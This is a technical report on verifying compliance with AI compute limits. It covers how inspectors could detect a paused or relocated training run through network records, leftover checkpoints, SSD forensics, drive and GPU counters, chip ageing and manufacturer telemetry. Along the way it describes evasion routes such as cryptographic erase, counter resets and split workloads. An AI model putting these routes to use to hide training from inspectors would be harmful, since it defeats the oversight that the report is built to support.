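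| Further evidence | Who usually holds it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large transfer between the sites | Network carrier, operator | A routine backup |
| The same equipment at both sites on different dates | Operator, with copies at shippers and suppliers | A sale or relocation of old hardware |
| Staff travel and building-entry records | Operator, travel companies, building security | Ordinary maintenance |
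| The same account, command and settings | Operator or customer | A separate run with the same software |
| Step numbers that continue from the first site | Operator or customer | Both sites started from a shared checkpoint |

Step numbers are probably the strongest evidence. Training software normally logs each step, and a resumed run continues the count. The example run would pause near step 432,000, so a log at the second site that began close to that number would be hard to explain as new training. The model's error is also a useful check, because it starts high and falls quickly in a new run, but in a resumed run it starts near its level at the pause. If both clusters use the same type and number of accelerators, the time and network traffic per step should be similar too.

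Carriers, the companies that run network lines between data centers, may have their own records of the transfer. These flow records typically contain addresses, times and volumes but not the data transferred. Many carriers record only a sample of packets, but that is enough to detect a transfer this large. A 14 TB checkpoint takes about 9 billion packets of ordinary size, so a sample of one in a thousand would still include about 9 million. The inspector could not tell from these records whether the file was a checkpoint or another encrypted file of the same size.

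Carriers keep such records for varying lengths of time, and many may discard flow records within weeks. Traffic totals can last longer. By default, Nokia's network-management software keeps detailed traffic statistics for one day, hourly figures for 30 days and daily figures for 90 days, according to Nokia's *What are the auxiliary database retention times?*. A daily total could reveal an extra 14 TB only if the line's traffic was otherwise steady. If the operator owns the fiber between its sites, there may be no carrier record. The gateway proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would record everything that crosses a cluster's boundary, but someone would have to install it before the run.

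An operator might instead move the machines. Shipping 2,500 servers, or hundreds of tonnes of equipment, would normally leave freight, insurance and perhaps customs records. NVIDIA's documentation shows that UFM Telemetry can also store the serial numbers of cables and switches, though some installations do not collect cable data by default. Finding the same serial number at both sites is good evidence that the hardware moved, but it does not show that the run moved with it. The weeks needed for shipping and installation would also weaken any match in timing between the two sites.

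### Can methods for split workloads find a run that moved?

A similar problem arises when a cloud customer splits one training run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) covers the case where each provider continues training a partly trained model from the previous one. A run that moves between sites has the same structure.

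Their method works as follows:

1. Each provider records the total operations, processing speed and network bandwidth of its customers' jobs. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above any one of them as potential training.
2. Providers report large jobs to a central body, which groups them by customer and adds up those that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
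4. If the combined operations or speed exceed the limit, the customer's jobs go to inspectors for a closer look.

The addition in the second step applies to a run that moved. Suppose the agreement's limit is again 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run used 4.1 × 10²⁵ at the first site and 0.9 × 10²⁵ at the second. For a legal limit of 10²⁶, Seferis and Fist suggest examining every job above 10²⁴, and both parts of this run are well above that. Adding them gives 5 × 10²⁵, which reaches the limit, even if nobody noticed the checkpoint transfer.

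The data-exchange test in the third step would be much less useful. Seferis and Fist base its threshold on the size of the model times the number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude. For the example run, with two-byte updates, that product is 2 TB × 432,000, or 864 PB. Even a threshold a thousand times lower would be about 60 times the size of the checkpoint.

Adding up jobs also produces false matches. The example cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours of any equally intensive work, so large inference services would often count as potential training. The method would also add together two unrelated training runs by the same company. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer real cases, which is reasonable for a screening method. However, a match does not establish that both sites were used for the same model.

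They argue from stated assumptions and do not test their case on real job records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, that each provider knows its customers, and that providers share what they record. The sharing may be the hardest to achieve. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes detecting a run spread across one provider's own data centers as relatively easy for that provider, but detecting one spread across several providers as much harder, because nobody has all the data in one place. Rahman and Tajdari note that the method also fails if customers disguise training well enough that providers misclassify it. Seferis and Fist reply in part that disguise can only add activity to a job, so its operations, speed and bandwidth stay above the thresholds.

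The method is weakest when the operator is a state or a company that owns both sites. There may then be no independent provider to report the jobs, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a state acting as a single customer can break a large workload into smaller ones that look harmless. The inspector could still add up the two sites' electricity records, but the total gives only an upper limit on the computing.

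## What remains on storage after checkpoints are deleted?

Whether the operator pauses the run or moves it, the original site's storage has held checkpoints, which are copies of the model. A recovered checkpoint would probably be the best single piece of evidence of a training run, but checkpoints are easy to delete. A deleted checkpoint can survive for weeks in a backup or on a hard disk, but on a flash drive it may be unrecoverable within minutes. Drives also keep running totals of data written, which last much longer but show little about what the data was.

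### What a run writes

Checkpoints usually make up most of the data that a run writes. The operator also stores training data, program code, container images, logs and evaluation results. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these files for Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters. The training data took up 63 TB in about 2,800 files, and a large container image took up about 20 GB. The launch scripts set the batch size and decided when to save checkpoints.

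An operator who deletes the checkpoints may overlook some of these smaller files, and other companies may have copies. For example, *From Detection to Recovery* describes runs logged with Weights & Biases, a tool that many teams use as an online service. Collecting training data can also attract attention. When Apertus users crawled the web from the Swiss computing center, outside internet providers raised alerts because the traffic resembled an attack.

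The working state saved with the model makes a checkpoint much larger than the finished model. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter in a common setup:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in 16-bit precision | 2 | 2 TB |
| Master copy in 32-bit precision | 4 | 4 TB |
| Two running averages based on past gradients | 8 | 8 TB |
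| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The last two parts make up the optimizer state, which the software uses to calculate the next change to each parameter. Training that resumes without the running averages can become unstable, according to *LLMTailor* (2026). Checkpoints from actual models are close to the predicted size. For example, the 102-billion-parameter model in *From Detection to Recovery* had checkpoints of 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter.

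If the example run saves a checkpoint every hour for 60 days, it writes:

1,440 checkpoints × 14 TB = 20,160 TB, or about 20 PB

An hourly checkpoint is realistic. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps, which would take 50 minutes at the example's 12 seconds per step. Developers often choose the interval with the Young–Daly formula, which balances the time spent saving against the work lost in failures:

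T = √(2δM)

Here δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. The example has 570 interruptions in 60 days, so M is about 2.5 hours. If storage accepts 150 GB per second, a save takes 93 seconds, and the formula gives an interval of 22 minutes. But developers sometimes use a different interval. For most of the run in *From Detection to Recovery*, it was about three times as long as the formula gives.

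Some techniques reduce the amount of data written to storage. Han and colleagues keep frequent, small updates in the servers' memory and send full checkpoints to permanent storage less often. *BitSnap* (2025) reports compressing the 16-bit parameters by a factor of 16 and the optimizer state by a factor of 2, which would shrink the example checkpoint to about 6 TB.

Operators also delete many checkpoints during a run to make room. *PRISM* (2026) describes an 8 PB storage system that serves about 8,000 GPUs and could hold at most 571 of the 1,440 checkpoints in the paper's example. Where space allows, operators may keep far more checkpoints than they need to resume. The run in *From Detection to Recovery* wrote about 680 TB of checkpoints in 55 days, and these caused most of the roughly 510 TB growth in storage use.

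### Deletion in a distributed file system

Large clusters use distributed file systems, which spread files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. Some servers hold metadata, such as each file's name, size, owner, dates and location, while others hold the contents, often split across many drives. One checkpoint can consist of hundreds to thousands of files, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025), because accelerators save their parts of the model separately.

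When somebody deletes a file, the system typically removes its metadata and marks the space as free. The contents stay on the drives until the system writes something else there or the drives erase them. Coles and colleagues put their checkpoints on hard disks in a 100 PB system, and hard disks generally don't erase free space on their own. If that system received only the example's hourly checkpoints and reused its free space evenly, it would take almost ten months to overwrite the oldest one. An 8 PB system would take 24 days.

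Even if a deleted checkpoint's contents remain, an inspector without the metadata may not know which pieces belong together, so reassembling a complete 14 TB checkpoint from hundreds of drives could be impossible. Complete files are more likely to survive as copies elsewhere, and some records of a file can outlast its contents.

| Copy or record | What it may preserve | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
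| Snapshot | Complete files from one moment | Often expires after days or weeks |
| Backup | Complete files, sometimes at another site | Costly for large checkpoints |
| Cache | Recently used data | Memory caches disappear when a server restarts |
| Old metadata and change logs | Names, sizes, dates and owners | No file contents |

A snapshot preserves the file system as it was at one moment, so a deleted file that it captured keeps taking up space until the snapshot expires. This is expensive for large checkpoints. If the operator of the example run kept only the latest three checkpoints, each daily snapshot would preserve another 42 TB, and 30 snapshots would take up about 1.3 PB. Many operators therefore leave temporary storage out of their snapshots and backups.

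Caches are less reliable. In *From Detection to Recovery*, each server loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into memory at the start of a session. A later session sometimes reused data that an earlier one had left there. An inspector who arrived before the servers restarted might find parts of a checkpoint in memory, if other work had not replaced them.

Old metadata may still be evidence of deleted checkpoints. A storage report or change log could list a new set of files every hour, each set totaling 14 TB, with step numbers in the names and the same account as owner, a pattern few other jobs would produce.

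Storage telemetry can show when a run saved checkpoints. *From Detection to Recovery* identified 523 checkpoints after the fact from bursts of writing in stored readings taken every 30 seconds. GPU utilization dipped briefly at the same times. The method doesn't require the checkpoint files, so an inspector could use it after an operator had deleted them. VAST Data, the storage supplier, shared the monitoring system with the cluster's other partners, so a supplier may hold an outside copy of such readings.

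### How flash drives handle deleted data

Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in pages of flash memory, which are grouped into blocks. A drive can write individual pages but can erase only whole blocks, so it can't simply overwrite old data in place, as Wei, Grupp and colleagues explain in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. Instead, it writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map to point there. The old version stays in the flash until the drive erases the block containing it.

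A drive also moves data between blocks to free up space and spread wear evenly, which can leave extra copies that ordinary software can't see. Wei and colleagues created 1,000 small files on an SSD and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. The drives they tested had 6 to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity.

Most modern operating systems also send drives a command called TRIM, which identifies data that is no longer needed. The drive can then erase that data, possibly within seconds, so deleted files tend to disappear quickly. If the drive loses power first, it may finish erasing when power returns, according to Coastal Carolina University's *SSD Forensics*. An inspector who switches on a seized drive can therefore lose evidence, even when using a write blocker, a device that stops the computer from changing the drive.

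### How much have researchers recovered?

The results depend largely on whether TRIM was on and how the researchers read the drive. Wei and colleagues removed the flash chips and read them directly. Other studies, including King and Vidas's *Empirical Analysis of Solid State Disk Data Retention* (2011) and *SSD Forensic* (2023), read the drive through its normal connection. The most recent study, *Static forensic analysis of file carving on SSDs* by Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah, compared two recovery programs.

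| Study | Year | Test | Recovered after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2011 | SSDs, chips read directly | 4.3 to 91.3% of file contents |
| King and Vidas | 2011 | 650 MB file, TRIM off | Nearly all on most drives |
| King and Vidas | 2011 | 650 MB file, TRIM on | Close to 0% |
| *SSD Forensic* | 2023 | 70 files on one SSD, TRIM on | No intact files |
| Dahlan and colleagues | 2026 | 88 files on two consumer SSDs | 52% or 92% of files, depending on the program |

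*SSD Forensic* found no intact files, even in a copy of the drive made one minute after deletion. Dahlan and colleagues recovered much more, perhaps because their drives had not yet erased the blocks. Even when nothing can be recovered through the drive's normal connection, copies may remain in its spare capacity. Looking for them there means reading the flash chips directly, which is slow and often destroys the drive. If the drive encrypts its contents, as many do, the data read this way will be unreadable.

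These experiments tested individual drives and small files, so their results apply only roughly to a data center. If each example checkpoint consisted of 1,000 files, a typical file would be about 14 GB, more than 20 times the size of King and Vidas's large file. Larger files seem harder to recover. *A Study on the Impact of TRIM and Garbage Collection* (Varghese, 2022) tested five SSDs and found that larger files were more prone to permanent loss. Hard disks offer a better chance of recovery. In *Challenges and Considerations in Data Recovery from Solid State Media* (Spalding, Tan and Babaagba, 2023), every SSD retained less deleted data than the hard disk.

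### What sanitization standards guarantee

Sanitization means making data infeasible to recover with a given level of effort. Organizations do this routinely when they sell, return or reuse drives. A widely used US standard is NIST's Special Publication 800-88. The current revision, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. The public draft from two months earlier describes three methods, each with a different guarantee:

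| Method | What it protects against | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the normal connection | Usually |
| Purge | State-of-the-art laboratory recovery | Potentially |
| Destroy | State-of-the-art laboratory recovery | No |

The difference between clearing and purging matters for flash because overwriting the space users can access may leave old data elsewhere on the drive. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of flash, but users can access only 900 GB. Software that overwrites those 900 GB may miss old data in the rest. According to NIST (2025), the final revision leaves most technical details to other standards and covers encryption in more depth.

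Many drives encrypt everything they store with a key kept inside the drive. Destroying that key, known as cryptographic erase, leaves the encrypted data in place but makes it unreadable. This can take less than a second, however large the drive. Recovering the data would mean breaking the encryption or guessing the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so 20,000 machines each testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10⁵³ years to try them all.

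Cryptographic erase, which destroys a drive's encryption key, makes the data unreadable only if the drive encrypted it from the start and nobody has another copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in the draft that backup keys could make the data readable again. Destroying one drive's key also does not affect backups of the files stored elsewhere. Customers who rent cloud storage usually can't reach the physical drives, so cryptographic erase may be their only way to purge data. An inspector should ask the storage provider about both keys and backups.

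Sanitization also depends on the drive doing what it reports. Wei and colleagues could check the built-in erase command on seven drives, and it worked reliably on only four. One of the others reported success with all its data still in place. Manufacturers may have improved their drives since 2011, but an inspector still can't take a drive apart to confirm that it has destroyed its encryption key.

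A blank drive is weak evidence of a violation, because operators have good reason to wipe drives to protect their customers' data. Under the draft, organizations should document sanitization, and it includes a sample certificate. An inspector can compare any such records with the operator's normal practice. If the operator had previously sanitized drives only when retiring them, but sanitized hundreds of working drives just after learning of the inspection, the blank drives would be much stronger evidence.

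### What lifetime totals can add

A drive's lifetime counters normally survive the deletion of its contents. Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG structure (nvme.h)* describes the health log of NVMe drives, the usual type of SSD in AI servers. Over the life of the drive's controller, the log records the amount of data written, the hours powered on, the number of power cycles and an estimate of wear. The count of data written omits metadata and may omit the drive's own internal copying, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Estimating the remaining life of a Mac’s internal SSD* (2022).

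Suppose the example run wrote its 20 PB to an 8 PB system like the one in *PRISM*, and the system used 260 drives of 30.72 TB each. Each drive's total would rise by:

20,160 TB ÷ 260 ≈ 78 TB

That is about two and a half times the drive's capacity. Extra data to protect against drive failures would raise the figure somewhat. The effect would be smaller on a larger system. A system scaled in proportion to the number of accelerators would hold 20 PB, and the checkpoints would fill it only once. On a 100 PB disk system like the one for Apertus, they would amount to a fifth of the capacity.

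An inspector can easily measure a 78 TB increase in a drive's total writes if someone recorded the total before the run, but otherwise can't separate it from everything else written to the drive. The checkpoints average only 3.9 GB per second over 60 days, or 2.6% of the *PRISM* system's peak speed. Databases, data preparation and permitted training can all write at that rate. Two years of such work would write about 245 PB across all the drives, and the run would add only 8% to that.

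The wear estimate is even less useful. Many data-center drives can withstand about one full write a day for five years, or roughly 1,800 full writes. Another two and a half full writes would use about 0.14% of that life, which may not show in the log because it reports wear only in whole percentage points. Hours powered on are also a poor measure of activity, because storage systems normally run all the time. They can still contradict an operator's account, since a drive with 2,000 hours on it could not have entered service last month.

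Stored readings from before and after the run would be far more informative than the live totals, because they could show when the 20 PB was written. The live totals can also be reset, as some sellers have done to pass off used drives as new.

### What a recovered checkpoint can prove

A recovered checkpoint can show that somebody was training a model, which power and traffic readings can only suggest. The clearest sign is the optimizer state, because inference doesn't use it but a run can't resume properly without it, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains. A checkpoint's size can therefore also indicate training. A trillion-parameter model ready for inference takes up about 2 TB in 16-bit form, while a full checkpoint is seven times as large. Even a fragment could help if it contained part of the optimizer state and enough information to identify it.

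A complete checkpoint may also indicate how much training took place. If it records step 432,000 and the settings give 16 million tokens per step, the model has processed about 6.9 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives:

6 × 10¹² parameters × 6.9 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total from the electricity records, but the calculation doesn't depend on them. The operator could have changed the step number or the settings, so the inspector should also test whether the model performs as well as expected for that much training.

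Several checkpoints are better than one because the inspector can use the interval between them to estimate the cluster's speed. If two are 300 steps and one hour apart, the cluster was working at about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is what 20,000 of the example's accelerators would achieve. With the training data and code, the inspector could also resume the run from one checkpoint for a few steps and see whether the model keeps learning normally. Matching the next checkpoint would be stronger evidence, but it would mean repeating all 300 steps, which would take an hour on a cluster of the same size.

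Checkpoints may also provide evidence of ownership that electricity meters and drive counters can't. The files can contain the name of an account or project, or the location of a company's private data. The parameters can also link the run to a developer. If a company later releases a model whose parameters are very close to those in the checkpoint, the two almost certainly share a training history, because separate runs from different random starting points produce very different parameters.

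The main weakness of this evidence is that people can copy checkpoints. Some open projects publish theirs, so a file on the operator's storage may be a download, or it may have been stolen from another company. The inspector still has to show that the file came from training at the site. A series of checkpoints whose dates match the bursts of writing in the storage telemetry would be good evidence of this, particularly if the scheduler's database lists a job running at the same times.

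## What do the accelerators themselves record about past use?

An operator can wipe its drives but will rarely want to discard 20,000 expensive accelerators, so an inspector will usually find them in the building after a pause. Most of their counters reset when the machine restarts. The few that persist mainly track memory faults and time in service, not computation. An inspector can use these to contradict a claim that the accelerators were new or switched off, but not to show that a training run took place.

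### What a data-center GPU counts

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI accelerators, documents its counters in some detail. Operators read them with the command-line tool nvidia-smi or with NVML, the software library behind it. Both rely on the driver, the software that lets the operating system use the GPU. The table draws on NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi and its *Field Value Enums*, a list of NVML readings.

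| Reading | What it covers | Does it survive a restart? | Can the owner clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used | Total since the driver last loaded | No | Yes, by reloading the driver |
| Utilization | The last second or less | No | Nothing to clear |
| Temperature and power | The present moment or the last second | No | Nothing to clear |
| Traffic on the GPU's links | Bytes sent and received | Probably not | Probably, by restarting |
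| Recent memory errors | Total since the driver last loaded | No | Yes |
| Lifetime memory errors | Total over the GPU's life | Yes | Not with nvidia-smi on the A100 or later models |
| Remapped memory rows | Faulty rows replaced with spare ones | Yes | nvidia-smi has no option for it |
| Driver time | Total seconds with the driver loaded | Yes | nvidia-smi has no option for it |
| Power-smoothing hardware | Percentage of its life remaining | Presumably | nvidia-smi has no option for it |

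The energy total is the most useful of the readings that reset. If each accelerator in the example draws about 1 kW on its own, its total rises by 1,440 kWh in 60 days. Totals of that size on 20,000 accelerators would be strong evidence of two months of heavy use, and the inspector could obtain them without the scheduler's database.

Whether the energy total lasts until the inspection depends on how the operator runs its machines. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the operator has turned on persistence mode. Without that setting or a constantly running monitoring program, the total could start again every time the training job restarted, or nine to ten times a day in the example. With either, the total lasts until something reloads the driver or restarts the server. The example's roughly 440 hardware-related interruptions would affect at most that many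 of its 2,500 servers, so many servers could run for the whole 60 days without a restart. An operator that paused the run and left the machines on might therefore leave most of the energy totals intact.

GPU utilization readings disappear almost immediately. Each one gives the percentage of time the GPU was running a program over a period of one-sixth of a second to one second. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed a stored series of these readings, which the GPU does not keep.

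An operator can also turn on a feature called accounting, which stores statistics for each program that has used the GPU, including how long it ran. Entries for programs that have ended remain until newer ones replace them or an administrator clears them. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, version 610 of NVML added sums from which a reader can calculate a program's average utilization. If accounting had been on throughout the example run, each accelerator could have an entry for every time the run restarted. These entries would show when and how heavily each accelerator was used, but they would probably be lost if the server restarted.

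### Lifetime totals on the board

Each GPU board has a small permanent memory called the InfoROM, which holds settings and some records of the GPU's condition. These records stay with the board if the operator ships it to another site. The GPU also reports a permanent serial number, which an inspector can compare with purchase and repair records to check that nobody has swapped boards.

Of the records an accelerator keeps, its memory error counts go back the furthest. Data-center GPUs store extra bits alongside their data so the hardware can detect accidentally flipped bits and correct most of them. The GPU keeps one count of these errors since the driver last loaded and another that lasts "for the lifetime of the device", according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024).

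On older GPUs, an administrator can reset the lifetime count. According to the manual NVIDIA published in May 2026, this is not supported on Ampere, the generation that began with the A100 in 2020, or on anything newer. But NVIDIA's *NVAPI Reference Documentation* describes a Windows function with an option to reset the lifetime counts, so an inspector cannot rule out that official software can clear them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

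Totals can also be wrong without tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a bug that made H100s report 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected errors. That is the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold, and the counter shows it when a miscalculation takes the count below zero. NVIDIA's change log mentions other fixes to error counting, so an inspector who compares two readings should check whether the driver version changed between them.

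When a row of memory becomes unreliable, the GPU permanently replaces it with a spare row. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* gives an example of a GPU with 640 banks of memory and eight spare rows for each. The InfoROM stores an entry for each replacement, and the driver writes a message to the server's log at the same time, so an inspector can match the two. A replaced row with no message could mean that the log had expired or that somebody had deleted part of it. The server's management controller can also read the number of replaced rows, so an inspector can check the figure without relying on the operating system.

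### Time in service

The total time that a GPU has had its driver loaded comes closest to a record of past use. The InfoROM stores this total, in seconds, in a "black box" record, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026). The example run would add about 5.2 million seconds, or 1,440 hours, to the total on each accelerator.

Driver time measures how long a GPU was available, since an idle GPU with its driver loaded accumulates time as quickly as one at full load. It can still give an upper bound on undeclared work. Suppose that each accelerator in the example cluster has 7,200 hours of driver time, or 300 days. If the operator can account for 6,500 hours of permitted work on each one, only 700 remain, which is less than half of what the run needed. If the operator can account for only 5,000 hours, the run would fit into the remaining 2,200. The total could also disprove a claim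 that the accelerators had arrived new a week before the inspection.

The total has no dates, so without an earlier reading the inspector can't tell which 1,440 hours belonged to the suspected run. The NVML function that returns the total first appeared in version 595. If a site has an older version, updating the driver could make the total readable but would reset the energy count, so the inspector should record that count first.

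Power smoothing leaves a trace more closely tied to training. Some recent NVIDIA systems have circuitry in the GPU that can smooth out the power swings of training. This circuitry wears out with use, and the GPU reports the percentage of the circuitry's life that remains. If the circuitry were built for five years of continuous use, the example run would use up about 3% of that life. An unexpected drop of that size across thousands of accelerators would be worth investigating. But operators can leave the feature off or use it with other work, and NVIDIA's manual does not explain how wear relates to hours of use.

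Less is public about accelerators other than NVIDIA's. Google's cloud customers can see current readings for its TPUs, such as utilization and memory use, but Google does not appear to have documented lifetime counters that an outsider could read. Huawei's management software for its Ascend accelerators reports memory errors and memory that the system has taken out of use. These records might serve the same purpose as NVIDIA's totals, but an inspector would have to find out, for each model, which ones persist and who can clear them. The inspector would probably need the manufacturer's help for both kinds of chip.

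### Do memory errors measure use?

More hours of use should produce more memory errors, so in principle an inspector could work backward from the errors to the chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3 run gives a rough rate. Over 21.2 million GPU-hours, Meta attributed 72 interruptions to the GPUs' main memory and 19 to the smaller memory inside the chips. At the same rate, the example run would have:

91 × (28.8 ÷ 21.2) ≈ 124 serious memory errors

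Even if the true rate were the same, chance alone could easily produce anything from about 100 to 150. The rate also varies between types of GPU. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) found that memory errors on a US supercomputer were about 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100. If the rate for the example's accelerators could differ from Meta's by that factor in either direction, the expected number would be anywhere from about 40 to 400.

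Because of the same uncertainty, an inspector who counted 124 new errors could conclude only that the accelerators had run for between 9 million and 92 million chip-hours. The electricity bill gives a much better estimate. With 124 errors among 20,000 accelerators, more than 99% of the accelerators would have no serious new error, so the inspector could learn almost nothing from the count on any one of them.

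Minor errors, which the hardware corrects by itself, are more common, which gives a larger sample. But a few faulty chips tend to produce a large share of them, so the total may depend more on those chips than on how long the cluster ran.

Error totals are more useful for testing a claim that the accelerators were idle. Cosmic rays and faulty cells can corrupt memory in an idle GPU, but the hardware usually detects the corruption only when something reads the affected data. If readings from before and after the 60 days showed more than 100 serious new errors, the accelerators had probably been in use. That use could have been inference rather than training, since inference also fills and reads the memory constantly.

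### How months of load slow a chip

Heavy use also changes the chip physically. A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. While it is on, some electric charge becomes trapped in the thin insulating layer under the gate, especially at high temperatures, and this raises the threshold. Fast-moving electrons cause further damage each time the transistor switches, and both effects make it switch more slowly. Manufacturers allow for this by running chips somewhat below their maximum speed, so users don't normally notice the slowdown.

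Engineers can measure the slowdown with a ring oscillator, which is a loop of an odd number of inverters, simple circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The signal can never settle, so it keeps going around the loop. If there are N inverters and each has a delay of d seconds, the loop oscillates at a frequency of:

f = 1 / (2Nd)

When the transistors become 1% slower, the frequency falls by about 1%. Many chips contain such circuits for factory testing, but usually only the manufacturer knows how to read them.

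Engineers have used this effect to detect recycled chips, which dishonest sellers remove from old equipment and sell as new. Zhang and Tehranipoor (2014), in *Design of On-Chip Lightweight Sensors for Effective Detection of Recycled ICs*, proposed adding two ring oscillators to a chip, one that ages whenever the chip is on and a reference that stays off except during measurements. Because both are on the same chip, comparing them removes much of the variation from manufacturing and temperature. Tests on chips made with an older, 90-nanometer process showed that the method could identify used chips. Zhang and Tehranipoor also proposed a sensor that counts clock cycles or switching activity and stores the count in write-once memory, which could detect even very short use. Such a sensor would keep a lasting record of an accelerator's activity, but it would have to be designed into the chip.

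An inspector has a harder problem than a buyer of supposedly new chips. Everyone expects accelerators in a data center to be used, so the inspector has to distinguish two years of permitted work from two years of permitted work plus a 60-day run. Ageing makes this difficult because it is fastest at the beginning. A common approximation is:

slowdown = A × tⁿ

Here t is the time under load, A depends on the chip and its operating conditions, and n is often around 0.2. Suppose a chip becomes 5% slower over five years of continuous load. The table shows how much of that slowdown the example run would cause.

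| Use before the run | Extra slowdown from 60 days of load |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Two years of continuous load | 0.07% |

New chips of the same model commonly differ in speed by several percent, so neither figure would stand out without an earlier baseline measurement of the same chip. Part of the slowdown also reverses once the load stops, so an inspector who arrived weeks after the pause would find a smaller change than one who arrived the next day.

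Averaging over many accelerators reduces random error, but not errors that affect every chip in the same way. If each measurement had a random error of 0.5%, averaging over 20,000 accelerators would reduce the error to about 0.004%, small enough to detect a shift of 0.07%. But if the accelerators were slightly warmer at the second measurement than at the first, the warmth could change the average by as much as the run did. If there was no baseline, spare accelerators from the same batch that had stayed in storage could provide a comparison.

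Even a perfect measurement of ageing would show only that the chips had been heavily used, because inference at full load would age them in much the same way as training. There appear to be no published tests of whether ageing can reveal the past use of AI accelerators, so for now this is a research idea that inspectors could not use.

### Tests that work only while the chip is busy

In a method from Monfared and colleagues, the inspector sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took, so the inspector does not have to trust the GPU's counters. If other work is using the same circuits, the answer arrives later. Monfared and colleagues tried three calculations on an otherwise idle GPU and then alongside language models of different sizes.

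| Test | GPU | No other work | 1.1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model | 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a number that solves a puzzle | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | Not tested |
| Calculation in steps that must follow one another | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | Not tested |
| Puzzle based on multiplying large matrices | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |

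These are averages, and individual results for the search puzzle vary widely because solving it depends on luck. With the 7-billion-parameter model running, the GPU would still finish about 31% of the puzzles within 19 seconds, its average time when running nothing else. So the inspector would need many results before drawing a conclusion.

The delay is not a direct measure of how much work the GPU is doing either. In the step-by-step calculation, another model using 12 GB of memory caused a smaller delay than the 1.1-billion-parameter model, which used 2 GB. The researchers explain that models use different circuits in the GPU, so they compete with the test to different degrees.

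A fourth test checks whether something else is occupying the GPU's memory. The inspector fills 60 GB of an H100's 96 GB with random data and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that has to read it. A model that needs 48 GB does not fit in the remaining space, so some of the random data must move to the computer's main memory. In the experiment, reading the data from there added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time. The test uses little power, but it takes up most of the GPU's memory throughout the monitoring.

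None of the tests can show past use. The delay comes from other work competing for the GPU during the test, so it disappears when that work stops. After the pause, an H100 that had spent two months on the example run would again take about 2.3 seconds in the matrix test, the same as one that had been in storage.

The tests could still help during a visit, for example to check whether accelerators that the operator describes as idle are actually idle. Monfared and colleagues have not set thresholds or measured how often the tests would give false alarms, and the competing work in their experiments was inference rather than training. They also propose identifying a GPU's model from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic. This could help an inspector confirm which GPU models are on site before estimating computation from energy use, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

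A reliable history would need a log that the operator cannot alter. Baker and colleagues list chips that log their own activity as one option for verification, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, and note that insecure chips might need replacing.

### What reaches the manufacturer

Monfared and colleagues point out that a manufacturer normally can't see what happens to a GPU after it ships. But some usage data is sent back, and the operator can't change the manufacturer's copy.

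Technical support requests are one source of evidence. NVIDIA's tool can produce an encrypted debug log for customers to send with a bug report. With hundreds of hardware failures in 60 days, the operator of the example run would have had many occasions to ask for help. A support request has a date and usually identifies the affected machines, and any attached logs may include error messages from weeks before. But it covers only the machines that had problems, and an operator with something to hide may choose to fix them itself.

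Monitoring services could provide much more. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced a service that collects readings such as power use, utilization and errors from a customer's GPUs and displays them on a website NVIDIA hosts. Customers must install the software themselves. If the operator had enrolled its cluster before the run, NVIDIA might hold readings for the whole period. If the readings stopped just as the suspected run began, that would also be informative. But an inspector cannot count on finding such a record, because enrollment is optional and an operator planning a forbidden run has an obvious reason not to enroll.

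Google makes TPUs and often runs the data centers that house them, so it would have its own readings from TPUs it rents to a customer. Those readings would be a useful outside source if the customer were under suspicion, but they would not be independent if Google itself were the operator under inspection.

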